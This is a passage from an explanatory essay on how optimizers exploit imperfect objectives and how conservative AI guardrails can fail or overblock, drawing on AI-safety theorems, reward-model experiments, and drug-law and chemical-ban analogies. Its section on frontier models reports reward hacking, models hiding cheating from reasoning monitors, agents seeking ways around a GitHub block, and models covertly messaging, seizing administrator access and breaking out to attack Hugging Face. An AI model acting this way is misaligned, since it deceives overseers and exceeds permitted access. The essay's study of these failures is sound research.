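That alone need not be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions for real damage. Suppose that for every utility level $u$, the feasible states that give the person at least $u$ form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Then for any $u$, optimizing any such proxy eventually pushes the person's utility down to $u$ or lower, provided that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, compactness means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad for the person. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell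 show that diminishing returns guarantee this, given some technical conditions. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some $u$, there is a proxy that a robot can optimize fully while the person's utility keeps returning to at least $u$.

The proof extends the same exchange argument. Because the set of acceptable states is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score. But the robot can still raise the score from there by shifting a little from an unmentioned attribute to a mentioned one. So the best proxy scores lie outside the acceptable set, and a robot that keeps approaching them must eventually leave the set.

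Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose the first two start at 1 and the others at 7, for a total of 16, and the system optimizes only the first two. The total rises to 20 when all four reach 5, and someone who stopped checking there would think the system worked. The total then falls to about 14.1 as the first two approach 7.07 and the others approach zero, which we can take as their minimum.

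Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't include a guardrail, but the exchange argument still works with one, as long as every risk the guardrail measures stays within its threshold. Plan B makes this kind of exchange, giving up children's long-term health for lower costs.

The model assumes that every attribute competes for the same resources and that the robot optimizes its proxy as far as possible. Real systems may stop optimizing much earlier, and some harms save no resources.

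### Too many failures to list

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer would need to make an objective safe. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its objective rewards few outages and successful simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer who knew about these tricks could forbid both, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

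Their main theorem puts a minimum on the information that the objective must contain about what the designer wants:

$$\text{information} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D_{KL}\big(\text{Bern}(v)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(q)\big).$$

Here $p$ is roughly the best chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. Performance below $v$ counts as catastrophic, and $q$ is slightly above the performance an agent achieves by optimizing an arbitrary goal. $\text{Bern}(v)$ is a yes-or-no event with probability $v$, and $D_{KL}$ is the divergence used earlier to compare hypotheses with the truth.

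With $p$ at one in a billion, $v$ at 0.5 and $q$ at 0.01, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. That much data can be stored, but it is far too much to write by hand. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be vastly larger, because describing one outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need to describe millions or billions of them.

The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. People don't learn about harm this way. Someone who knows that lead in the water is bad will also suspect cadmium. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes that share the same value. They argue that the number of clusters would still be enormous, but their argument relies on the assumption that similar outcomes are equally attainable. If designers can describe harm with a few very broad clusters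 that a capable agent can nearly always reach, they could need much less information.

### Patch the design or abandon it?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented on Yudkowsky's article that he agreed with most of it but drew a different lesson. He thought that maximizing an explicit goal while adding ad hoc penalties to exclude bad solutions looked "totally doomed". Reasonable people, he thought, would therefore mostly work on other designs. If nobody can define a goal explicitly, he argued, the answer is to build a system that doesn't maximize an explicitly defined goal. He also suggested that AI researchers who dismiss the problem may only mean that advanced AI will not have explicit goals.

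Yudkowsky replied that he and Christiano might really disagree about whether advanced AIs will maximize anything over a rich space of options, and that he thought they would. He expected Christiano to cite approval agents, which take the actions that an overseer would rate most highly, but he bet that these would also maximize something once somebody worked out the design in detail. He promised to explain more clearly in the article that the problem comes from maximizing in a rich domain when nobody can specify values exactly.

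Christiano's objection applies to many uses of conservative guardrails, including the exploding-bandit experiment, where the guardrail only filtered the choices of an agent seeking high payouts. If Christiano is right, designers should focus less on adding interpretations and more on the system that proposes the plans. An AI that imitated experienced water engineers would rarely propose Plan B.

But a city that wants cheaper water than its engineers can already provide has a reason to use an optimizer. Marklund and colleagues argue more generally that the great promise of very capable AI is that it could do things people don't know how to do, and that this requires objectives that reward outcomes. So Christiano is probably right that patching is a poor foundation, but Yudkowsky has good reason to expect people to build maximizers anyway.

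### Learning the rule behind the patches

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, proposes a way to make patches more useful. He imagines a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and the owner has to forbid that too. Armstrong suggests that the robot should treat the patches as examples and infer from them that it shouldn't break any vases.

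Armstrong hopes this could extend much further. An AI given rules against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying drunk people might infer that it should not imprison small children. He leaves open whether any collection of patches is rich enough to support such inferences, and whether the AI might learn to manipulate people instead.

One commenter was optimistic because neural networks trained by the usual methods tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this helps only when the rule people want is the simpler one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, for example, the simplest explanation of its rewards may be that they come from button presses. Armstrong later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post.

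Later work describes the same problem in more general terms. *Concept Extrapolation* defines the skill an AI would need as safely extending a concept from a narrow training situation to a wider one. *Reward splintering for AI design* points out that most labels, such as "happiness", stand for several features that usually occur together. In familiar cases of poisoning, a toxic substance, sudden illness and lasting damage may all be present. Plan B involves the substance and the damage without the sudden illness. An AI that detects that these features have separated could ask people whether the label still applies, instead of deciding for itself.

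Learning from patches would probably help with lead. If the city had already rejected Plan C and several other toxic treatments, a capable AI could infer that residents object to toxins in general. But patches record only the harms that somebody has noticed. An AI can generalise from those to similar harms, but it has much less evidence about harms unlike any of them.

The speed of correction matters too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person can guarantee improvement by repeatedly resetting the robot's objective to the attributes that matter most at that moment. The guarantee requires the robot to change the world slowly compared with how quickly the person reacts. If a city discovers lead poisoning only after ten years, correcting the next plan doesn't undo the harm to children who drank the water. The robot must also waste no resources; otherwise, the best policy in the worst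 case is to switch it off immediately. Finally, the person has to know how much each attribute currently matters, including those that the robot's objective omits.

### Where the argument fails

In a small domain, people can examine every option. If a treatment plant has only 12 dosing settings, engineers can study each one for years before letting an AI choose among them. They may still overlook a harm that nobody understands, but if they forbid a setting, the AI can't switch to a similar one that they haven't examined.

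A weak search also reduces the danger. In the second column of the table, an optimizer that examines only ten plans picks a harmful one about 1% of the time. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, an agent with even very limited information about what the designer wants can do better than it could with none, if it has a suitable objective and does not optimize too hard. The theorem does not show designers how to find that objective or the right level of optimization.

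The argument also fails for harms that are unrelated to the goal, as in the last column of the table. But a designer who doesn't know what the missing harm is will find it hard to show that it is unrelated to the goal.

Even when the score is wrong, optimizing it can still do good. We can write the score $M$ as $G + \xi$, where $G$ is the plan's real worth and $\xi$ is the amount by which unseen harm makes the score too high. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study what happens as the optimizer demands ever higher scores. If $G$ and $\xi$ both follow bell curves, the average real worth of plans scoring above a high level $m$ is approximately

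$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\; m,$$

where $a$ is the variance of $G$, $b$ is the variance of $\xi$, and $c$ is their covariance. If real worth varies more than unseen harm, this fraction is always positive, so plans with higher scores really are better on average. With variances of 4 and 1 and no covariance, for example, 80% of each extra point of score is real worth.

The remaining 20% is unseen harm, which also grows without limit as the search continues. Someone who cares only about the overall balance of good and bad might accept this. But a conservative guarantee is meant to limit the probability of harm no matter how good the plan is in other ways, so it can fail even in this benign case.

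The outcome is worse if unseen harm has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the error determines whether optimizing too hard is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example with a heavy-tailed error in which the average real worth falls towards zero, its minimum, as the score rises, because the highest scores come almost entirely from the error.

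In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured the errors of reward models, which score language models' answers during training. They found the errors consistent with light tails, but warned that heavy tails are common in the real world and that the errors of future reward sources could have them.

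## Evidence from AI training, drug law and chemical bans

Reward models also provide the closest controlled test of a conservative bound. Researchers can train several, give each answer the lowest of their scores, and let a language model search for answers that score well. A guardrail that uses the highest of several risk estimates works in much the same way, although reward models usually measure overall quality rather than harm.

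### Trusting the lowest score

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained groups of five much smaller reward models on its preferences, and the models in each group differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the preferences, because human raters disagree at about that rate.

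Optimizing against a single reward model usually improves answers at first and then makes them worse, which researchers call overoptimization. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining scores from five reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. When they generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the best, the last two rules, which are more conservative, prevented overoptimization. Final quality was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model. When some preferences were reversed, it was up to about 75% higher, but the plain average still led to overoptimization.

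Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model to raise its score, was harder to control. The conservative rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered quality.

Coste and colleagues point out that using the lowest score prevents overoptimization as long as at least one reward model does not overestimate the true quality, which is another form of coverage. Their experiment couldn't test what happens when the training preferences omit something important, because the same large model supplied the preferences and scored the results.

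Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with preferences from real people. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and turned each model into five reward models. They could then compare ensembles of reward models built from different pretrained models with ensembles built from the same one.

The reward models were about equally accurate on familiar text. The largest ones matched human preferences about summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when Eisenstein and colleagues optimized against one reward model, the others gave much lower scores to the outputs it rated highest, especially if they had different pretraining. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed these differences.

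Ensembles did better than single reward models. A larger reward model scored the top summary from a batch above an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time when the top summary was chosen with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Using the ensemble's lowest score was generally worse than the other rules, though for summaries it did slightly better than taking the average score at the smaller sizes.

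Eisenstein and colleagues also found five kinds of bad output that the ensembles did not prevent, because all their members rewarded them. In assistant training, the share of answers with lists rose to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy instead, summaries got shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that makes few claims is less likely to contain an error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolate in the same mistaken way on outputs far from their training data.

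### When every judge makes the same mistake

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that nobody can detect a fully shared error from the scores alone. Suppose five judges all give a confidently worded answer two points too many. Their scores would be exactly the same if the answer really were two points better and none of them had made a mistake. In general, if $q$ is the true quality of an answer and $e_j$ is the error of judge $j$, then for any amount $h$

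$$q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h).$$

The scores fit both descriptions equally well. Disagreement doesn't help, because a shared error changes every score by the same amount.

The proof covers every rule that uses only the judges' scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that the rules Coste and colleagues used are approximations or limits of a single formula, but choosing among them cannot recover information that the scores lack. The same problem affects newer methods such as the one in *Judging the Judges* (2026), which uses the spread between judges as part of the training signal.

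Errors are often only partly shared. If $J$ judges have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the error of their average score has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

If the correlation between judges is 0.5, averaging five of them leaves 60% of the variance of a single judge, and no number of judges could reduce it below 50%. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. In another, five reward models chose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Together they chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average. Ranking answers by the lowest score any model gave them was no better than ranking them by their average score, within the precision of the test, but the model that wrote the answers was so weak that most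 problems had no correct answer to choose.

Shared errors can ruin training. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model on school maths by asking an evaluator whether each answer was correct, without revealing the real answer. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. But when they trained the model for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to fill its solutions with empty assurances that its conclusion had to be right.

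Rentschler and Roberts then replaced the single evaluator with four. They averaged the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities, so one very low probability greatly reduces the combined score. For example, if three evaluators give an answer 99% and the fourth gives it 0.01%, the ordinary average is 74%, but the combined score corresponds to about 10%. Accuracy still collapsed, because the model found bad solutions that most evaluators accepted.

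Giving the evaluator the correct answers to 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and even giving it 1% largely prevented the collapse. This fits Afrin and Shihab's proof, which implies that people need outside evidence or extra assumptions to identify a shared error. A guardrail's equivalent of a known answer would be a plan whose real harm people already know, so this remedy works only for recognised harms.

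### Blocking one exploit and training again

Yudkowsky's argument also predicts that when designers block one exploit, the optimizer will move to another. To test this properly, researchers need two training runs that differ only in whether the exploit is blocked. Clean before-and-after cases are still scarce, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of AI evaluation, recommends that reports of reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task) state whether the behaviour continues after the loophole is closed.

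The best evidence comes from Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They taught a small language model to occasionally produce 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as bare claims to be correct, then trained it on maths problems with another model as the judge. They predicted that it would first exploit the kind with the highest "exposure", which is how often the model produces that kind multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, a kind that makes up 4% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about six undeserved rewards per step.

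Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the kind of worthless answer with the highest exposure came first in all 12. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of these runs with one kind blocked. In two runs, they blocked the kind the judge accepted most often, but the model had been exploiting a different kind and still did so. In the other two, they blocked the kind the model had exploited, and it exploited another kind instead, starting 10 and 20 steps later in runs of 300 steps.

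This supports the prediction, though only two runs test it directly. The replacement had to be something the model already produced fairly often and the judge often accepted, but it didn't have to resemble the blocked exploit. In one run, the model never switched to the expected replacement, probably because the judge accepted it only slightly more often than the model's answers in general (30% versus 26%), so switching would have added little reward.

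In the experiment, exploitation never occurred on easy problems, where honest answers usually earned the reward. It also did not occur in six runs with a judge that accepted each kind of worthless answer on at most 0.4% of problems. Closing nearly all the known gaps therefore prevented exploitation, but the researchers could detect only the 14 kinds of worthless answer they already knew.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, repeated the cycle of exploit and patch many more times. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations, from which they removed the amendments that had closed loopholes. They then trained a language model to propose plans that scored well under the rules. Each time a plan exploited a loophole, their program added a rule against it and training continued. Plans that broke an added rule received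 no reward.

In the 32 historical systems, the trained model found 61% of the loopholes that real amendments had closed. A model given new rules in the same way but no further training found 43%. Making penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but had little effect on the total number the model found.

When the researchers extended training to 100 rounds in five of the systems, the best scores levelled off early, but new loopholes kept appearing. Later plans for drug patents and credit cards used the original scheme, adapted to the wording of the new rules. Liu and colleagues explain that many of the added rules banned the visible form of a scheme but not its mechanism. This closely resembles the nearest unblocked strategy that Yudkowsky describes.

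But another language model simulated the society, and the trained model may have read about some of the real loopholes before the experiment. A program wrote the new rules, and skilled lawmakers might have written rules that held longer. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism and don't claim to measure how much damage it would do in the real world.

### Reports about frontier models

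Evidence from the most capable models is less controlled. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the evaluation group's scoring code instead of solving the tasks. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies, so they could identify them as something users didn't want. The right meaning of "solved" was therefore available in the models being scored but missing from the scoring code.

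Instructions made surprisingly little difference to how often a model reward hacked. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR results in which the model reward hacked in 80% of attempts with the original prompt. The rate was also 80% when the prompt asked the model not to cheat, 70% when it asked the model not to reward hack, and 95% when it asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. A general prohibition in the prompt therefore didn't work, even though the model apparently understood it.

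Rates of reward hacking vary widely. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites METR figures of 0.7% on a general set of tasks and over 30% on research engineering tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0% for two Claude models released in 2025 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A rate of 0% is only modestly reassuring, because *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that a model's tendency to exploit one setting does not predict its behaviour in another.

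Some evidence suggests that optimization makes exploitation more common. DeepSeek-V3, a sibling of R1-Zero without its reinforcement learning, had an exploitation rate of only 0.6% on the same benchmark. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares four pairs of open models and finds that reasoning training raised the rate by 32% to 170%. The evidence on general capability is less clear. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models usually hacked more and one that found the opposite.

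Rogero also describes two cases in which a developer closed one route and AI systems tried another. After the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, agents looked for other commands to get around the block. In a much more serious case in 2026, OpenAI models in training used an internal software system to pass messages to one another and later gained administrator control of it. OpenAI revoked that access, patched the flaws and continued training. Days later, the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

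Rogero's report comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The sequence resembles the happiness machine, but nobody repeated the training without the patch, so the models might have found the second route even without it.

Penalties can also change how a model exploits a task without stopping the exploitation. Rogero cites 2025 research by Baker and colleagues on monitors that read a model's written reasoning. If developers include such a monitor in the training reward, the model can learn to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat. The penalty applies to cheating that is visible in the reasoning, so the nearest unblocked strategy is the same cheating with reasoning that looks more innocent.

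But blocking exploits often helps. According to *Every Model Cheats*, making the environments in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* harder to exploit reduced exploits by 87.7%. If models had replaced every blocked exploit with another, the total would hardly have fallen. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour, but that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

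Another remedy is to remove the faulty reward that causes the behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* explains that a reward for a "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and further training spread these metaphors to other modes. OpenAI removed the reward. If it had kept the reward and banned only the word "goblin", "gremlin" would have been an obvious substitute.

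### Drugs designed to be legal

In drug law, the optimizers are people. Many countries ban drugs by listing chemicals or families of chemicals, so manufacturers can profit from unlisted drugs with similar effects. The European Union Drugs Agency was monitoring more than 1,000 new psychoactive substances at the end of 2024, according to its *European Drug Report 2025*. Of these, 47 first appeared in Europe that year, down from 101 in 2014.

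A ban on a whole chemical family can shift the search for substitutes to another family. In 2019, China banned all variants of the opioid fentanyl, and new fentanyl variants largely stopped appearing in Europe. Nitazenes, opioids with a different chemical structure, took their place, and all seven new opioids reported in Europe in 2024 were nitazenes. For buyers and sellers, the nearest substitute was the drug with the most similar effects, despite its quite different chemistry.

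The United Kingdom's Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since May 2016, takes a more general approach. It bans producing or supplying almost anything that people are likely to take for its psychoactive effects. A substance counts as psychoactive if it affects someone's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The Act exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs that an older law already controlled. It makes possession for personal use an offence only in prisons and similar institutions.

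The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that the Act had largely ended open sales. More than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling the drugs. Use among adults under 60 in England and Wales fell from 0.7% in the year before the Act to 0.4% in the year after. The review also found less harm to health overall. But street dealers took over some of the supply, the use of synthetic cannabinoids remained high among homeless people and prisoners, and new substances continued to appear. The review could only compare periods before and after the Act, so other causes may have contributed.

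The Act removed most of the legal advantage of changing a molecule, so it solved much of the problem with lists. The street dealers who remained were breaking the law rather than exploiting a gap in the definition. An AI system whose plans all have to pass a guardrail can't ignore the rule in the same way, unless it can bypass the guardrail. In this respect, a better definition might help more with AI than it did with drugs in Britain.

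Even this broad definition had a gap. In 2016, the government's advisers concluded that "poppers", which people inhale for a brief high, fell outside the Act because they do not directly affect the central nervous system.

### Replacing bisphenol A

Chemical bans can lead to harmful substitutes even when nobody is looking for a loophole. Manufacturers used bisphenol A in plastics, food-can linings and till-receipt paper. It can mimic the hormone oestrogen, and the EU has tightly restricted it in receipt paper since January 2020. Many manufacturers switched to bisphenol S, a closely related chemical. The European Chemicals Agency reported that the amount of receipt paper made with bisphenol S in the EU roughly doubled between 2018 and 2019.

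In *Bisphenol S and F*, Rochester and Bolden (2015) reviewed 32 studies and concluded that both substitutes for bisphenol A were hormonally active. On average, bisphenol S was about a third as potent as bisphenol A in mimicking oestrogen, and bisphenol F was about equally potent, but the results varied widely. Most of the studies tested cells rather than living animals. In January 2023, the European Chemicals Agency added bisphenol S to its list of substances of very high concern because it can damage reproduction and disrupt hormones.

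These findings establish a hazard, but they don't show that the switch did as much harm as continuing with bisphenol A would have. The harm also depends on how much of each chemical gets into people's bodies. If exposure stayed the same, a substitute with a third of the potency might have reduced the effect on oestrogen.

The two chemicals were similar because manufacturers want a substitute that does the same job in the same machines, and a chemical with nearly the same structure is a good candidate. Such a chemical is also more likely to have the same effects on the body. Plan B is dangerous for a similar reason. The treatment that makes it cheap also makes the water corrosive.

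We can't use cases like bisphenol S to estimate how often bans lead to harmful substitutes. People remember bisphenol S because scientists eventually found the hazard, while safe substitutes get little attention and substitutes with undiscovered hazards get none. In training experiments, researchers can count failures, as Lyu and colleagues did in their 36 runs, but only the kinds they already know how to recognise.

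## Widening the set without forbidding everything

Britain's general drug ban closed gaps that lists of chemicals had left open. A designer could try the same with a guardrail by adding interpretations of harm until hardly any harm could fall outside the set. But as long as the guardrail still uses the old interpretations, a new one can only raise the conservative bound or leave it unchanged, so each addition may block safe plans as well as dangerous ones.

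### When the worst case is always 1

For an action $a$, the bound is the largest $P(H_i \mid a)$ among the consulted interpretations. Suppose that for every action, including doing nothing, harm is certain under at least one interpretation. The bound is then 1 for every action. This bound is correct, because no probability exceeds 1, and the set may well contain the right interpretation, but the guardrail forbids everything. With a threshold of 5%, it also forbids everything if every action has a risk above 5% under some interpretation.

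In the water example, adding two interpretations of harm is enough to forbid every option. The first counts any change to the water's chemistry as harm, which blocks Plan B but also Plan A, the routine dosing change. The second counts any failure to improve the supply as harm, which rules out doing nothing. Some residents distrust all additives, and some health officials think neglect is a harm, so the designer can't dismiss either interpretation as a trick.

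Coverage and usefulness are still compatible in principle. A set that contains only the right interpretation permits every plan that is really safe enough, and a larger set permits a plan as long as all its members do. But a designer who doesn't know the right interpretation has to include many wrong ones, and any of them may block a safe plan.

### How many hypotheses can block a plan

With $N$ equally weighted hypotheses, the harm bound of Bengio and colleagues requires $\alpha$ to be below $\delta/N$, so doubling the set halves the permitted $\alpha$. A smaller $\alpha$ allows more hypotheses into the credible set. To find the largest possible number, let $w_n$ be the posterior of the hypothesis ranked $n$th, and $S_n$ the running total up to and including it. Each of the $n$ hypotheses in that total has a weight of at least $w_n$, so $S_n \ge n\,w_n$. The $n$th hypothesis belongs to the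 credible set only if

$$w_n \;\ge\; \alpha S_n \;\ge\; \alpha\, n\, w_n,$$

which means that $n$ is at most $1/\alpha$.

Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and $\delta$ is 0.05. Then $\alpha$ has to be just below 0.00005, and the credible set can have about 20,000 members. If the top hypothesis has 10% of the weight, the limit is about 18,000, which the set reaches when each of the others has 0.005%. Any one of them can block a plan that all the rest consider safe. (To show that the set is finite, Bengio and colleagues use a looser inequality, which would allow about 46,000.)

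If each of 18,000 hypotheses had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly blocking a particular safe plan, the plan would have about one chance in 66 million of passing. Real hypotheses are much more correlated than that, and nearly all of them might allow a routine that people have followed safely for decades. They would be more likely to block a new kind of plan, and new plans are the main reason for using an optimizer.

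Tap samples can remove hypotheses that are wrong about the world, but not those that are wrong only about what counts as harm. So a neglected but correct meaning of harm stays in the set, and so does "any change to the water's chemistry".

Data about harm could rule out hypotheses that are too cautious, but it could also rule out some that aren't. Suppose the hypothesis that any chemical change is harmful starts with 0.1% of the weight and predicts a 50% chance of complaints after each dosing change, while the leading hypotheses predict almost none. If nobody complains, it drops out after five changes. But a hypothesis that counts lead poisoning as harm, and wrongly predicts that people will notice it quickly, would drop out just as fast after five months of Plan B without complaints.

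Bengio and colleagues' bandit guardrail rejected almost every action when $\alpha$ was close to 0, and they list overcaution as their first open problem. They note that some simple theories may fit an arbitrarily large dataset and still imply that harmless actions are harmful, and ask whether anyone can limit how much this hampers the agent. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

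### What people's behaviour cannot rule out

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that inferring what people want takes more than their behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. A designer therefore needs something more to discard bad interpretations by observing what people do. This applies even to simple cases, such as inferring that residents who buy water filters presumably don't want contaminants in their water.

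In this model, a person has a reward function $R$, which represents what they want, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all their biases. The AI knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, and has to find a pair $(R, p)$ for which $p(R)$ equals that behaviour.

Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because the planner might ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. A woman who filters her water may value her health and plan well, but she may also want nothing and filter out of habit, or want to be poisoned and be consistently wrong about how to achieve it. If nothing else narrows down the reward, then for every policy the AI could adopt, there is some reward function under which it falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

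Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. Since a pair has to reproduce the person's behaviour, it can't be much simpler than the behaviour. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum, because a short program can construct each of them from the behaviour. The first is that the person wants nothing and acts by rote, the second is that they want to do exactly what they do, and the third is that they want the opposite and always choose the worst action by their own standards.

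The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify human biases in detail. For example, people will pay more for something after seeing an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the sensible explanation is longer and state this as a conjecture, but they prove that reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward gives another explanation of about the same length.

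The reversed explanation is especially bad for a conservative guardrail. Suppose the sensible reward has half the weight and reversing the signs takes ten extra bits. The reversed reward then has about 0.05% of the weight, ten times the threshold for the credible set above. Since the reversed reward counts any improvement in residents' health as harm and the sensible reward counts any damage to it as harm, the guardrail can approve only plans that leave their health unchanged.

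To exclude such explanations, a designer needs premises about what people value or how well they plan. Observation alone can't supply these premises, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People must share many of them already, since they often agree about what somebody else wants. Even a modest premise, such as that people rarely want to be poisoned, makes the reversed reward implausible. The result therefore doesn't establish how often a guardrail with reasonable premises would err. It also depends on the programming language, because somebody could design one in which the sensible explanation has the shortest code.

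### What a perfect definition would still cost

Guards would still overblock even if we knew the right definition of harm. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) studies guards that check a language model's outputs against a fixed set of forbidden outputs, called a policy. A policy is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and correctly reports whether an output is forbidden. A list of banned phrases is decidable, but a ban on all programs that would perform a harmful action when run is not. A program might perform the action only after some other computation finishes, and no algorithm can determine for every computation whether it will finish.

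Amer and colleagues prove that if a model can produce every finite text and the policy is undecidable, any guard that blocks all forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. If the guard wrongly blocked only finitely many outputs, a programmer could list them as exceptions. The guard and the list together would then classify every output correctly, so the policy would be decidable, contrary to the assumption.

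A guard can wrongly block infinitely many permitted outputs and still rarely make an error. A finite list of outputs can account for more than 99% of what a model produces. A guard that passes the permitted outputs on that list and blocks everything else never passes a forbidden output, and it blocks a permitted one less than 1% of the time. Amer and colleagues show that such a guard exists for every policy and every error rate above zero. But for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can construct the right guard from every possible list. Somebody would have to work out which of the common outputs are permitted. An optimizer's best plan might also be too uncommon to be on the list, in which case the guard would block it even if it were permitted.

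The theorem also doesn't apply to a model with a fixed limit on the length of its outputs. An exact guard exists for such a model, though it may be hard to find. The theorem doesn't apply either to a monitor that watches a program run and stops it before it takes any action listed as harmful. That monitor can be exact, but only with respect to the list, so the list still has to cover the actions that are actually harmful.

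Amer and colleagues warn that overblocking can itself be unsafe, because people may need the blocked information to recognise a danger or correct a bad policy. In the city, a guard that blocks all discussion of how to poison a water supply might also block an engineer's warning about lead.

### Giving simple interpretations more weight

Designers can include every computable interpretation of harm and rely on a preference for simpler ones to limit the influence of eccentric ones. This approach fails completely if the data contain no information about harm.

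One hypothesis combines the correct model of the world with the rule that every outcome is harmful. The true hypothesis combines the same model with a long description of the real harm. The first has a higher prior because its rule is so short, and since both make the same predictions, the first always has a higher posterior too. The credible set consists of the hypotheses with the highest posteriors, so if it contains the true hypothesis, it must also contain the one that calls every outcome harmful, and the bound is then 1 for every action.

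A designer can delete that rule by hand, but "every change is harmful" and "everything that happens on a Tuesday is harmful" are hardly longer. Even if simplicity is a good guide to how the world works, many overcautious rules are simpler than an accurate account of harm, which is complicated because people are. A designer who gives those rules less weight is using a judgement about what people value, so coverage again depends on that judgement.

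### Comparing a plan with doing nothing

A guardrail could instead measure how much a plan adds to the risk of harm. It would block plan $a$ if, under some consulted interpretation,

$$P(H_i \mid a) - P(H_i \mid \text{do nothing}) > c.$$

The LawZero theorem on dangerous predictors already uses a similar comparison with a system that never answers.

This solves part of the problem. If an interpretation treats every outcome as harmful, no plan adds risk. If it treats any failure to improve the supply as harmful, doing nothing already has a risk of 1, which no plan can exceed. Doing nothing always passes because it adds no risk compared with itself, so the guardrail can no longer forbid every option. But an interpretation that treats any chemical change as harm still blocks Plan A.

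The comparison also means that the guarantee limits only the harm that the AI adds, not the total. Suppose the city's current treatment is already corrosive and has a 70% risk of causing lead poisoning. A plan with a 74% risk adds only four percentage points, so it passes at a threshold of 5%, as does leaving the treatment as it is.

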